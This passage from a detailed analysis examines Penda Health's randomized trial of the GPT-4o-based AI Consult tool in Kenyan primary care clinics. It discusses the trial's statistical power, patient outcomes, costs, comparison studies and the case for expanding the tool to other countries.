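To show that a treatment is no more dangerous than the alternative, researchers usually run a noninferiority test. Before the trial, they choose the largest increase in harm they would accept, and the treatment passes only if the confidence interval rules out anything larger. Agweyu and colleagues set no such limit. If they had chosen a 25% increase in the odds (an odds ratio of 1.25), the tool would have passed on treatment failures overall, where the interval stops at 1.08, but failed on hospital admissions and deaths, where it extends to 1.94.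 The trial therefore offers some reassurance about treatment failures overall, but very little about admissions and deaths.

The reviewers' judgments of individual cases do not fill this gap, because reviewers can hardly tell when an officer looked less closely at a patient after seeing a green check mark.

### Patient satisfaction

Research assistants interviewed some patients on the day of their visit. They asked whether the patients would recommend the clinic, whether the officer had dealt with their concerns, how thorough the visit had been and how clearly the officer had explained what to do next. The results cover 826 patients, 415 in the AI group and 411 in the control group.

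The median satisfaction score was 4 out of 5 in both groups, and the middle half of patients gave scores of 4 or 5. The adjusted odds ratio for high satisfaction was 1.02, with an interval from 0.70 to 1.49. Patients were about equally satisfied in both groups, though the survey could have missed a moderate difference. It also had little room to detect an improvement, because most patients were already satisfied, and people may be reluctant to criticize a clinic they have just left.

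Denniston also said that AI had not undermined patients' trust. The survey supports this only in a narrow sense, because patients did not know whether their own officer had the tool. Their answers suggest that officers with the tool did not become less attentive, but the survey could not measure how patients would feel if they knew that an AI model was checking their own officer's work.

### Follow-up calls in the rollout study

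In the rollout study's eight-day calls, patients rated how they felt on a five-point scale from "much worse" to "much better." Korom and colleagues counted everyone who felt the same or worse as not feeling better, a group that included 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 4.3% of the others. The table gives this result and four other measures.

| Outcome | Without the tool | With the tool | P value |
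|---|---|---|---|
| Not feeling better at the eight-day call | 4.3% | 3.8% | 0.23 |
| Saw a pharmacist | 3.5% | 3.4% | 0.69 |
| Went to another clinic or hospital without a referral | 2.9% | 3.0% | 0.80 |
| Made an unplanned visit to Penda | 6.2% | 6.0% | 0.53 |
| Feeling worse at a one-day call | 2.2% | 3.3% | 0.74 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The first is about five patients per 1,000, the same size as the trial's estimate. By a rough calculation, its 95% confidence interval runs from 13 fewer patients per 1,000 to three more, also close to the trial's range.

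This does not independently confirm a benefit. Many of the same clinicians probably took part in both studies, and about 60% of the patients in the rollout study never answered the eight-day call. Patients with and without the tool were equally likely to answer, but those who answered may have differed from those who did not. The overall difference would disappear if, among the patients Penda could not reach, the share not feeling better was just 0.3 percentage points higher with the tool than without it.

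Unplanned visits to Penda are better evidence in this respect. The narrow confidence intervals imply that Penda counted these visits for nearly all patients in the seven weeks of coaching, presumably from its own records, so the count did not depend on who answered the phone. The groups differed by only two visits per 1,000, which chance could easily explain. These visits are also similar to the return visits that count as failures in the trial, except that a patient might come back with a new problem.

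The one-day calls add almost no evidence. Penda called only patients with more severe symptoms, and about 500 answered. The higher rate with the tool gives little reason for concern, because the published intervals imply that it reflects about six patients compared with three.

Korom and colleagues also found that patients given a medicine the physician raters judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care outside Penda (7.9%) than patients given only appropriate medicines (12.3%). Korom and colleagues infer that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they feel they need. Alternatively, clinicians may prescribe unnecessary medicine mostly for mild illnesses, which soon pass and give patients no reason to go elsewhere.

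If the first explanation is right, better prescribing could make these outcomes look worse. A mother who leaves without an antibiotic for her child's cold may come back three days later because the child is still coughing, and her visit could count as a treatment failure. This probably had little effect on the trial's result, since officers with the tool gave antibiotics to feverish patients almost as often as officers without it. It would matter more in a study of a tool that reduced antibiotic prescribing.

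## Why the trial could not settle whether patients benefit

The trial's results are consistent with the tool lowering the odds of treatment failure by as much as 45% or raising them by as much as 8%. The range is this wide largely because the researchers enrolled only enough patients to detect a very large benefit, not a moderate one.

### A trial built to detect a halving

Agweyu and colleagues planned for treatment failure to fall from 2% of patients without the tool to 1% with it. They wanted an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if that happened. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of patients needed in each group:

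n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

p1 and p2 are the failure rates without and with the tool. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 2% and 1%, n is about 2,300.

Because the trial randomized officers rather than patients, the researchers allowed for a design effect of 1.5, which multiplied the number of patients needed by 1.5, to about 3,500 per group. They also expected to lose 10% of patients, and dividing by 0.9 gives about 3,900 per group, or 7,700 in total. Their target of 9,000 left some margin.

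A 23% reduction, roughly what the adjusted odds ratio suggests, would take failures from 2% to 1.54%. The gap between the groups is then less than half as wide, and because the formula divides by the square of the gap, the number of patients needed rises more than fivefold. The formula gives about 12,900 per group, which becomes 19,300 with the design effect and 21,500 with the allowance for loss. The total is about 43,000 patients, or 39,000 with the 1% loss the trial actually had. The trial analyzed 9,347 patients, which gave it only about a 28% chance of detecting a reduction of this size.

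The failure rate in the control group was 2.0%, which matches the 2% that Agweyu and colleagues had assumed in their plan, although they write that failures were rarer than expected. If the tool had halved failures, there would have been about 140 in total. There were 196, so the effect was smaller than that.

The trial did answer the question it was designed for, which was whether AI Consult could cut treatment failures at Penda from 2% to 1%. That fall would be an odds ratio of about 0.49, which is below the confidence interval's lower limit of 0.55, so AI Consult very probably does not halve treatment failures there.

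A halving of failures was optimistic, and the paper does not explain why the researchers chose it. The rollout study found 13% fewer treatment errors. Even if treatment errors caused every failure, and failures fell by the same proportion as errors, the tool would have prevented only 13% of failures. But the rollout was still running when PATH announced the trial in March 2025, so the researchers did not have that estimate.

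### Why a longer trial at Penda would not have been enough

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks. At that pace, Penda could have enrolled 43,000 in about a year, but extra patients seen by the same officers would have added less information than one might expect.

The design effect depends on how many patients each officer sees:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

In this formula, m is the number of patients per officer, and ICC is the intracluster correlation, which measures how alike the results of one officer's patients are. With about 90 patients per officer, a design effect of 1.5 implies an ICC of about 0.0056. Even an ICC this small increases the design effect substantially when m is large. If the same 103 officers had seen 43,000 patients, the design effect would have been about 3.1. After losses, those patients would have provided as much information as 12,500 independent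 ones, about half of the 25,800 that the trial would have needed.

On this assumption, the 103 officers could not have provided the equivalent of more than about 18,000 independent patients, however long the trial ran. The assumption seems reasonable, since the width of the trial's confidence interval implies a design effect of about 1.4. Detecting a 23% reduction with 90 patients per officer would have required nearly 480 officers. Penda has just over 100, so the trial would have had to include clinics outside Penda.

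### Where the figure of 139,000 comes from

NPR reported a much larger estimate from Bilal Mateen of PATH, who said a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. It also quoted him as saying that treatment failures "are just too rare in primary care," so a reader would naturally take 139,000 as the number needed to detect a difference in treatment failures.

The trial paper suggests that the 139,000 figure belongs to a different outcome. Agweyu and colleagues discuss hospital admissions and deaths, then cite simulations showing that detecting modest differences in "rare clinical events" would require more than 100,000 patients. The University of Birmingham's press release also ties "more than 100,000 patients" to hospitalization and death. Neither source gives the exact figure or the assumptions behind it.

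The table applies the formula to both outcomes, with the trial's design effect and allowance for loss.

| Outcome | Rate without the tool | Reduction to detect | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2% | 50% | 7,700 |
| Treatment failure | 2% | 23% | 43,000 |
| Treatment failure | 2% | 13% | 142,000 |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.37% (17 of 4,654) | 30% | 135,000 |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.37% (17 of 4,654) | 23% | 239,000 |

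A total near 139,000 could come from either a 30% reduction in admissions and deaths or a 13% reduction in treatment failures, so arithmetic alone can't show which outcome the figure refers to. Based on the paper and the press release, it most likely refers to admissions and deaths. It is not the number needed to confirm the 23% reduction in treatment failures that NPR reported in the same passage.

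The simulations came from two researchers outside the author team, in a personal communication dated July 25, 2025. Enrollment had ended nine days earlier, and the last patients were still in their 14-day follow-up. Agweyu and colleagues say the simulations used "the initial results reported," which could mean early trial data or results from the rollout study, published that month. After discussing the cost and logistics, those involved decided not to extend the trial.

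### Most patients recover anyway

Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, said in the University of Birmingham's press release that much of primary care deals with conditions that clear up by themselves. Better clinical reasoning may therefore change outcomes only slightly.

The two Penda studies support this. In the rollout study, physicians found a treatment error in about 57 of every 100 visits without the tool. In the trial, only about 2 of every 100 patients without the tool had a treatment failure. Even if every failure resulted from an error, only about one error in 28 would have led to a failure.

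These figures also allow a rough estimate of the tool's effect on failures. In the rollout study, it prevented about seven treatment errors per 100 visits. If one error in 28 leads to a failure, the tool would prevent about 2.5 failures per 1,000 patients. The model-based estimate from the trial was five fewer failures per 1,000, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. That range includes 2.5, so the better ratings are compatible with the uncertain patient results. The true number could be higher than 2.5 if red alerts catch the most dangerous errors, or lower if many of the errors existed only in the notes.

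This explanation for the trial's result has the best evidence. It also implies that the average patient benefits little, even if a few benefit a lot.

### Good clinics, short follow-up and half-followed advice

Agweyu and colleagues suggest that Penda had less room for improvement because its audits and feedback had already made its care good. But more than half of its treatment plans contained errors, so decisions could still have improved substantially. Patients' 14-day outcomes had much less room to improve, though that could also be because their illnesses were mild. Only a comparison with weaker clinics could show how much Penda's quality affected the results.

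The two-week follow-up was too short to show some possible benefits. Treating high blood pressure takes longer than that to prevent strokes, and a child's missed heart defect may cause no problems for months. But longer follow-up would reveal such benefits only if the tool had changed the care of long-term conditions. Officers with the tool did not diagnose more hypertension or test more people for diabetes than officers without it. A benefit is more likely for anemia, which GPT-4o often pointed out, but the trial paper does not report the number of anemia diagnoses.

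Officers followed much of the advice only in part, which probably weakened its effect. If, to use invented numbers, perfect adherence would prevent 30% of failures and partial adherence achieved half of that, failures would fall by 15%. The trial was far too small to detect a reduction of that size.

That reasoning works only if the unfollowed advice was worth following. The expert panel at Penda thought it usually was, but the evidence from Kano, Nigeria, is less encouraging. Abaluck and colleagues found that the language model there made 3.75 recommendations per patient and that health workers followed about a third. On tests and prescriptions, the recommendations were about as likely to move a plan away from the on-site physician's choices as toward them. Health workers were only slightly better than chance at picking the recommendations that brought their plans closer to the physician's,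 so following more of the advice would have done little good.

GPT-4o may also have limited the benefit. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better, and they describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time. A stronger model could catch more problems and raise fewer needless alerts, but officers could still ignore good advice.

### What the control officers already knew

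Probably few officers were new to AI Consult when the trial began. All 16 clinics had the button version when Agweyu and colleagues audited it in 2024, and by September of that year clinicians were using it in nearly half of visits. Officers in both groups had this experience, so it did not favor either group. But anything they had learned from the button version reduced what the automatic version could add.

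Earlier use of AI Consult 2 may be a bigger problem. If the researchers assigned officers to groups afresh, about half of the control officers who had been in the rollout had just lost access to the tool.

The trial appears to have assigned clinicians to new random groups instead of reusing those from Penda's rollout, though neither the trial paper nor PATH's summary of the protocol mentions the rollout groups. Penda had split its clinicians evenly within each clinic for the rollout, so reusing those groups would probably have avoided extremes such as Kawangware, where nearly all of the trial's patients saw an officer with the tool.

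Some officers may have kept their assignments from the rollout, but the evidence is weak. The six Nairobi clinics along the Thika Road corridor supplied 43% of the AI group's visits and 34% of the other group's in the rollout, compared with 46% and 35% in the trial. A new random assignment would repeat an imbalance in the same direction about half the time. If officers did keep their assignments, the AI group would have started the trial with weeks of practice and the control group with none, which would have made a benefit easier to detect.

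Suppose the assignments were new, the tool prevents 30% of failures, and half of the control officers kept a third of that benefit after losing access. Failures in the control group would have been 5% lower than otherwise, and the trial would have measured a 26% reduction instead of 30%. If those officers had kept the entire benefit, it would have measured 18%. Earlier exposure could therefore have made a real effect harder to detect, but it probably could not have hidden a large one.

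Control officers could also have learned from colleagues during the trial. One clinician told Korom and colleagues that better notes "had a ripple effect on non users of AI." Yet the share of visits that started with a red response barely changed among clinicians without the tool, even though they worked beside colleagues who were improving. Such learning was therefore probably a minor factor in the trial too.

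Some officers in the control group may also have asked a chatbot on their own phones. They had AI Consult 2 disabled but kept their usual sources of information, and Agweyu and colleagues do not report how often anyone did this.

### The tool may make little difference

A simpler possibility is that AI Consult has little or no effect on how patients fare. The explanations above apply only if the tool helps patients and the trial failed to detect the benefit.

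Some evidence supports this. The raw count of failures was slightly higher with the tool. Officers' decisions about antibiotics and blood pressure hardly changed, and unplanned return visits in the rollout study were almost equal in the two groups. Most of the other explanations also rest on facts that the researchers already knew when they planned for failures to halve: Penda audited its clinics, primary care patients usually recover, and follow-up would last 14 days.

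A reader's conclusion should depend partly on what seemed likely before the trial. Suppose a skeptic's best guess was that the tool had no effect, with 95% confidence that the true odds ratio lay between 0.70 and 1.43. Combining that view with the trial's adjusted result gives an odds ratio of about 0.87, with a range from 0.68 to 1.11. The skeptic would now think there was an 87% chance that the tool reduces failures, but would expect a reduction of only about an eighth.

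This calculation assumes the adjusted odds ratio is correct. If the adjustment is doubtful, the estimate should be closer to no effect. A small benefit seems more likely than none, but the trial alone does not justify much confidence that there is one.

### What should a trial of a general-purpose tool measure?

AI Consult comments on everything from colds to pregnancy, so any benefit is spread thinly over many conditions. The main outcome to measure is therefore less obvious than in a trial of a malaria drug, and Agweyu and colleagues call the choice for such a tool an open question.

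Hospital admissions and deaths are the most important outcomes and the least subjective. But they are so rare in primary care that a trial would probably need well over 100,000 patients to detect a difference.

Measuring symptoms requires far fewer patients, because every patient has a result. If researchers recorded how many days each patient took to feel well, and the standard deviation (a measure of how much patients vary) was four days, a trial of the same size could detect an average difference of about seven hours. According to PATH, the research assistants planned to ask on days 3 and 14 whether symptoms had improved, so some of the data needed may already exist, although the main paper reports only failures. However, a cold lasts about as long with good treatment as with bad, so a trial could find no difference in recovery even if the tool spared many patients useless drugs.

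Clinical errors are so common that a small study can detect a change in them. By the same formula, about 2,500 visits would be enough to detect the fall in treatment errors that the rollout study found. This is why both Penda studies could find significant improvements in physicians' ratings but not in patients' health. However, reviewers have to judge the errors from notes that the tool helped write.

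The study in Kano avoided that problem by using on-site physicians. Research staff also offered tests for malaria, anemia and urinary infection to patients with relevant symptoms, even if no one had ordered the tests. This gave the researchers a correct answer to compare with the health workers' plans. But for ethical reasons the physicians treated all the patients, so the researchers could not find out whether patients would have recovered faster under the revised plans.

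Another option is to study a single condition. Penda's trial included only 315 patients with a fever of at least 38°C, too few for a clear answer on antibiotics. A trial limited to such patients would need about 1,300 of them to detect a rise in correct decisions from 46% to 56%. It would be quick and cheap, but it would not test the tool's value for chest pain or anemia.

The best compromise is probably for researchers to choose a few common conditions in advance and check officers' decisions against laboratory tests or a second examination. They would still need to count admissions and deaths, mainly to watch for harm, and ask every patient about symptoms. None of these measures captures the full value of a general-purpose tool, but together they would show whether decisions improve along with the notes.

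### Other trials of language models in care

A Chinese trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 shows how much a trial's conclusions depend on the choice of outcome. *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Basu, 2026) reviews the trial in detail. Tao and colleagues tested PreA, a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in AI Consult. PreA questions patients before they see a hospital specialist, then sends the specialist a report with one to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

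The researchers randomly assigned 2,138 patients at two hospitals to use the PreA chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or receive usual care. All three main outcomes favored the chatbot. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who used it alone, compared with 4.4 minutes for those who received usual care. Specialists rated care coordination 3.7 out of 5 for the chatbot-only group and 1.7 for the usual-care group, and patients rated ease of communication 4.0 and 3.4, respectively.

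PreA succeeded on its main outcomes with less than a quarter as many patients as Penda's trial, but those outcomes were much easier to change. Basu points out that specialists in the usual-care group received only the patient's age and sex, so almost any report would have seemed better. The reduction in consultation time also does not count the time patients spent typing answers to the chatbot beforehand. The PreA trial did not measure whether diagnoses were correct, whether patients came back or whether anyone was harmed.

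| Study | Who used the language model | Main comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penda, Kenya (Agweyu and colleagues) | Clinical officers, during the visit | Treatment failure in 9,347 patients | No significant difference |
| PreA, China (Tao and colleagues) | Patients, before seeing a specialist | Consultation time and ratings of communication and coordination, 2,069 patients | Shorter visits and better ratings |
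| Kano, Nigeria (Abaluck and colleagues) | Health workers, after drafting a plan | Each plan before and after advice, judged by a physician who had seen the patient; 660 patients in the full study | Little or no improvement |

In the Kano study, the researchers randomized the order in which a physician read each patient's two plans, rather than randomly assigning patients to care with or without the model. Because of a software error, physicians always read the unassisted plan first during the opening weeks, so the researchers used only the 491 later visits for the physicians' ratings. Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the model's advice and overwhelmingly said they found it helpful. Their enthusiasm resembles the survey results at Penda, and in Kano it was a poor guide to whether the plans had improved.

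Agweyu and colleagues also cite a small Japanese trial in which notes drafted with a language model were better than notes that clinicians wrote alone. Like the Chinese trial, it measured the work around a consultation, not whether patients recovered. Marcus, in *Have LLMs improved patient outcomes?*, quotes the cardiologist Eric Topol, whose review of the research found "very little evidence for LLMs benefiting patients or doctors for health outcomes." Few trials have measured health outcomes, and of the three in the table, only Penda's followed patients after they went home.

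## The case for using AI Consult in other countries

Bilal Mateen of PATH, a co-author of the trial, told NPR that he is working to bring AI Consult to health systems around the world. In the trial paper, Agweyu and colleagues call for larger studies to find out whether patients get a modest benefit, and they do not propose such an expansion. A health ministry could introduce the tool and study it at the same time.

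### Plans, money and countries

PATH does not appear to have named a second country for AI Consult, or a start date or budget for introducing it there. Its projects elsewhere in Africa use different tools. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* describes a telephone service for rural health workers. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* describes a "silent" trial in Rwanda, which tests how well models answer health questions in Kinyarwanda before health workers rely on them. Gilbert (2026), in *PATH's next chapter in digital health innovation*, describes a second Rwandan project, in which software listens to visits to help supervisors check that the right patients get referrals. Gilbert, who runs PATH, also announced new regional centers for Africa and the Asia-Pacific, but did not say that either would introduce AI Consult.

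Easy Clinic, the company behind Penda's medical record system, has a commercial interest in expansion. Its chief executive, Girish Mohata, said the rollout study strengthened its goal of expanding worldwide, according to CIO Africa's *Easy Clinic's AI Tool Cuts Diagnostic Errors, Featured By OpenAI*. That article describes AI Consult as Easy Clinic's tool, whereas Korom and colleagues call it Penda's and say Penda developed it with the vendor. Anyone who wants to use it in another country will need to know whether Penda or Easy Clinic can license it.

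The largest program for African clinics is Horizon 1000, which the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced in January 2026. They committed $50 million in money, technology and technical support to reach 1,000 primary care clinics by 2028, according to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026). That is about $50,000 per clinic, part of it in kind. The program starts in Rwanda, with Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria to follow, according to Jerving's *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health* (2026). Six months after the announcement, allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) still described the 1,000 clinics as a plan.

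OpenAI's announcement mentions neither Penda nor AI Consult. Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, said the country would create decision support for its more than 60,000 community health workers, Medical Device Network reported. These workers usually have far less training than clinical officers and see patients in villages and homes, so a tool for them would differ a lot from one that checks a full medical record.

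The Gates Foundation will spend at least $1 billion over two years on AI for health workers, farmers and teachers, according to *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026). Wellcome has also announced a $60 million initiative to evaluate health AI, which it is funding with the Gates Foundation and one other funder. The first round is for decision support tools that are ready for frontline workers in Africa and Asia to use, according to J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) initiative*. Applications closed in April 2026. AI Consult seems to fit the description, but J-PAL's page does not list the winners.

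The Gates Foundation pays for both the rollout of health AI and much of the research on whether it works, including Penda's trial. It had no part in running that trial. Still, a ministry that wants independent advice may find few experts in this field without some link to the foundation.

### Why expand now?

Supporters of expansion point to the poor quality of existing care. Agweyu and colleagues cite research on deaths in low- and middle-income countries that good health care could have prevented. In 60% of these deaths, the patient had already reached the health system. That figure covers hospitals as well as clinics, so a primary care tool could affect only some of these deaths. But it means that building more clinics will not be enough if the care inside them is poor.

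Training more clinicians would help, but it takes years. Mateen (2026) points out in *When developing AI for health, scale needs rails* that Africa has about a quarter of the world's disease burden and 3% of its health workers. Bill Gates said in Rwanda in July 2026 that health inequality will grow if Africa gets AI only after rich countries have benefited from it (allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026)). That is a good reason to start testing early in Africa, but a weaker one for skipping the tests, because an early rollout would not narrow the gap if the tool did nothing for patients.

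Physicians gave better ratings to diagnoses and treatment plans made with the tool at Penda, and reviewers found no serious harm that it had caused. GPT-4o cost only four cents per patient, or about half a cent for each of the seven or eight responses per visit.

At that price, even a small benefit could be worth having. The trial's model-based estimate was that the tool prevented one treatment failure for every 200 patients. If that is right, the model fee comes to $8 per failure prevented, slightly less than the $10 cost of a Penda visit. But the estimate's uncertainty range includes no benefit, and the fee is only part of the cost. If the full cost were 50 cents per patient, each failure prevented would cost $100. That would be much harder to justify, since most failures did not put the patient in hospital.

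### Does the tool pay for itself?

Agweyu and colleagues found that antibiotic spending was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool (95% confidence interval 4 to 25 cents), after adjusting for clinic and officer. They conclude that the tool could save money overall, since this reduction is larger than the fee for the model, but warn that the full cost of owning the tool may change this conclusion.

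Penda has about 240,000 visits a year of the kind in which clinicians use AI Consult. Based on the trial's figures, GPT-4o would cost about $9,600 a year and antibiotic spending would fall by about $36,000. The remaining $26,000, or about $1,650 per clinic, would have to cover all other costs. At the low end of the confidence interval, the antibiotic savings would cover only the cost of GPT-4o.

| Item | Amount per patient | Where the figure comes from |
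|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 cents | Measured in the trial |
| Lower antibiotic spending | 15 cents saved (4 to 25) | Post hoc analysis of the trial |
| One extra minute of an officer's time | 5 cents | Assumes that an officer costs $3 an hour |
| 3.4 extra minutes, as in the rollout study | 17 cents | Same assumption |
| Integration, support, prompt updates, training and coaching | Unknown | No published figure |

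The extra staff time could easily cancel the saving. One extra minute per visit, about the most the tool added in the trial, would use up a third of the saving, and the 3.4 extra minutes in the rollout study would use up all of it. Clinics with idle staff could absorb the extra time, but a busy clinic would need to hire people or let patients wait longer.

The saving is also uncertain because Agweyu and colleagues looked for it after the trial, in several categories of medicine, and found similar spending in almost all of them. The confidence interval for antibiotics implies a P value of about 0.006, which is fairly strong evidence for a single comparison. If there were ten categories and the tool affected none of them, the chance of at least one result this extreme would be about 6%. The saving is more likely to be real than a fluke, but another study should confirm it before anyone budgets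 for it.

Lower spending also doesn't prove that patients took fewer antibiotics. Feverish patients got them almost as often with the tool as without it. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the saving may come from cheaper drugs, or from changes among all patients that were too small to detect in the feverish group. Cheaper drugs would save patients money but would do little to slow antibiotic resistance.

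The amount saved will depend on local prices. Antibiotic spending averaged $3.85 per patient in the control group, so the reduction was about 4%. In a public system that buys the same drugs for a quarter of the price, a 4% reduction would save just under four cents per patient, about as much as GPT-4o costs.

Whether a clinic gains financially from prescribing fewer drugs also depends on how it is paid. When a patient pays cash or an insurer pays for each drug, the patient or insurer saves money, while the clinic loses sales and still has to pay for the tool. Small clinics that earn more by over-prescribing would have the least reason to buy it. Under capitation, an insurer instead pays a clinic a fixed sum for each person enrolled, so the clinic keeps what it saves on drugs. Penda Health's *Personalized Antibiotic Stewardship Initiative (PASI)* describes such a contract with Kenya's public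 insurer covering over 30,000 people.

### The costs of connecting each clinic

The biggest unknown in the table is the cost of setting up and supporting the tool. Penda could add AI Consult to 16 clinics at once because they all use the same medical record system. According to Mateen, most African developers instead have to integrate with each facility's records separately and sign a separate contract with each buyer.

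He contrasts this with the United States, where a national catalogue gives a code to each medical service, including some that use AI. Once a tool has a code, any insurer can set a price for it, and the developer does not have to negotiate with every hospital. Only a handful of African countries have adopted nationwide SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary for medical records. Without a shared vocabulary, "gastroenteritis" in one clinic's software may not match the same diagnosis in another's. GPT-4o can handle varied wording because it reads free text, but a programmer still has to connect it to each record system and decide when the system should call it. Clinics that keep paper records would first need computers, reliable power and an internet connection.

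Mateen also warns that when grants to African health startups end, governments and insurers are seldom ready to take over the payments. The same problem applies to his own plans for AI Consult. A donor could easily pay the four cents for years, but the staff who maintain prompts and coach clinicians would need permanent salaries. Gates Foundation head Mark Suzman told Bishop that savings from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health. A clinic that has lost its nurses or drug supply to those cuts has more urgent needs than AI Consult.

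### Expanding without proof that patients benefit

When PATH launched the trial in March 2025, Mateen said that uses of AI in care need "rigorous research that demonstrates benefits for both patients and healthcare systems" (PATH). The trial did not demonstrate a benefit for patients, so by that standard AI Consult is not yet ready for wide use.

After the results came out, Mateen told NPR that giving clinicians better information would have an "important incremental effect." Supporters can point out that health systems adopt many things without a trial of patient outcomes, such as textbooks, refresher courses and most guidelines. Few people would demand proof that a senior colleague's advice reduces treatment failures. If AI Consult is like these, better decisions and no sign of harm may be enough to justify using it.

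The comparison has some force, but whether the tool improved decisions is disputed. The evidence that it did comes mainly from physicians reading notes that the tool had helped to write, and the trial's counts of specific decisions hardly changed. The tool also differs from a textbook, which does not interrupt a clinician several times a day, and from a colleague, who can look at the patient. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, a commentary on AI Consult and the wider field, warns against celebrating before the evidence is complete.

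A ministry would also be choosing between AI Consult and other uses of the same money. Penda, which IFC describes as one of the best performers in Kenya, had already improved its care under fixed rules before it had a language model. A clinic that is now at the level where Penda started might gain more from simple reminders and regular audits than from AI Consult. No study has compared the two approaches in such a clinic.

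### Clinics unlike Penda's

Agweyu and colleagues caution that results from one private, urban network may not apply to rural or public clinics. They also suggest that the tool could help more where care is weaker, because there are more mistakes to correct. Both are plausible, and whether the tool would help more or less in those places probably depends on why care is weak.

GPT-4o can supply some of the knowledge clinicians lack, but it has less to offer where they lack tests or medicines. Several of its best catches at Penda were cases of anemia, which it identified from blood counts the patients had already had. A clinic without a laboratory would have no such results to give it. An alert that recommends a drug is also of little use if the clinic doesn't have the drug, and repeated advice of that kind would lead clinicians to dismiss the alerts.

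Diseases also vary by region. Malaria is uncommon in Nairobi, and only 59 patients in the trial got antimalarials. In much of Nigeria, or even in western Kenya, malaria is one of the first diagnoses to consider in a feverish child, and the trial provides almost no evidence about how AI Consult would handle it. Penda's prompts also contain Kenyan guidelines, Kenyan brand names and exceptions for equipment that Penda does not have. Clinics in another country would have to rewrite the prompts and then check again for false alarms.

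Language may be a bigger obstacle for some workers. Penda's clinicians write their notes in English, GPT-4o's strongest language. A model that answers well in English may not do so in Kinyarwanda, so PATH chose to test models in Kinyarwanda before using them with Rwandan patients. PATH is also collecting medical questions and answers from Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda so that anyone can test a model on local medicine, according to its *Large language models for health equity*.

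The safety of AI Consult depends partly on its users' training, because clinicians have to reject its bad advice. Penda's clinical officers rejected only about four in ten of the unsafe red alerts, and community health workers, who have less training, would probably catch fewer. In Kano, on-site physicians saw little improvement from a different tool, which is another reason not to assume that Penda's ratings will carry over.

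### Errors, oversight and the Kenyan regulator

Nicholas Okumu, the surgeon and AI researcher at Kenyatta National Hospital, told NPR he worries that new AI systems could give bad advice that leads to grave errors. The evidence from Penda is partly reassuring, because the expert panel rated about 4% of red alerts unsafe or inappropriate and reviewers attributed no deaths to the tool. However, harms too rare to detect in 16 clinics could still affect many patients across a continent.

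One thousand clinics as busy as Penda's would have about 15 million visits a year. If bad advice harmed one patient in every 7,000 visits, a rate the rollout study could barely have detected, it would harm more than 2,000 people a year. If the tool also prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, there would be 75,000 fewer failures a year. Both figures are hypothetical, but they show why a health system that expands the tool needs a way to find harm, including harm that occurs when the tool fails to show an alert.

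Penda has a quality team that reads safety reports, listens to complaints and fixes the prompts. Many public clinics have nobody to do this, so a ministry, a hospital, PATH or the software company would have to do it for them. The choice would affect how willing staff were to report problems.

Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, will not oversee AI Consult for now. It decided that the tool fell outside its remit, so the researchers did not apply for the permission that an experimental device would need. Agweyu and colleagues do not give the board's reasons, but a likely one is that the clinician makes every final decision.

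The board's decision does not mean that it judged the tool safe. An ethics committee, two county governments and Kenya's science commission did approve the trial, and the Ministry of Health and the Digital Health Agency approved the rollout study. But these approvals covered only the studies, which had consent forms and, in the trial, a safety board. Such protections usually end with the study. If no regulator covers the product itself, a company could change the prompts or the model a week later without asking anyone.

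AI Consult has not been through device approval in Kenya, which strengthens Okumu's argument for continued oversight. Regulators in other countries would each require a separate application, and they may decide differently from Kenya's.

Governments will also have views on data, since AI Consult sends patients' notes, without names, to an American company. In November 2026, Kenya's top official for medical services, Ouma Oluga, met the head of global health at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. The Ministry of Health's *PS Oluga Explores Opportunities for AI in Healthcare Delivery* reports that they discussed keeping health AI in line with the national strategy, which includes data sovereignty, or a country's control over its own data. The meeting was exploratory, but it suggests that Kenya is not committed to one supplier and that a tool whose model can be replaced may be easier to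 sell.

### Access instead of checking

Jonathan Chen, a physician and data scientist at Stanford University who did not work on the trial, called it important because it went beyond simulated tests. But he told NPR that AI may have its biggest impact on "timely and consistent access to medical care," which the trial did not study. He suggested that AI could talk with patients directly, or draft notes for a health worker to edit, which would leave the worker time to see more patients.

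The median visit in the trial took 11 minutes, so a drafting tool that saved two minutes per visit could let an officer see about 22% more patients in the same shift. AI Consult doesn't save time this way, because it reviews what the officer has already typed and often prompts the officer to add more. After the rollout study, OpenAI raised similar ideas to a drafting tool, including a voice interface and software that takes actions in the record once a clinician confirms them.

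But these would be new tools, and Penda's results provide little evidence about them. AI Consult works as a second opinion because the officer commits to a diagnosis first. If AI wrote the first draft, the officer would have to check it for mistakes, and officers at Penda caught fewer than half of GPT-4o's mistakes. Faster visits would help only where patients are waiting, and not a family that lives a day's walk from the clinic. A chatbot on a phone might help that family.

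Clinics may also have to choose between improving access and improving quality. If note-taking takes two minutes less, a manager can have officers use that time to see more patients or to act on alerts. In a crowded clinic with five or six patients an hour, seeing more patients may be the better use, which is a good reason to take Chen's view seriously when choosing what to fund.

### Replacing GPT-4o

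Any country that adopts AI Consult now would probably use a different model from the one in the trial, because GPT-4o is old and its supplier can withdraw it at any time. Penda does not appear to have said publicly which model it uses today. Unless it has kept GPT-4o, there is no published evidence on how the current version performs in its clinics.

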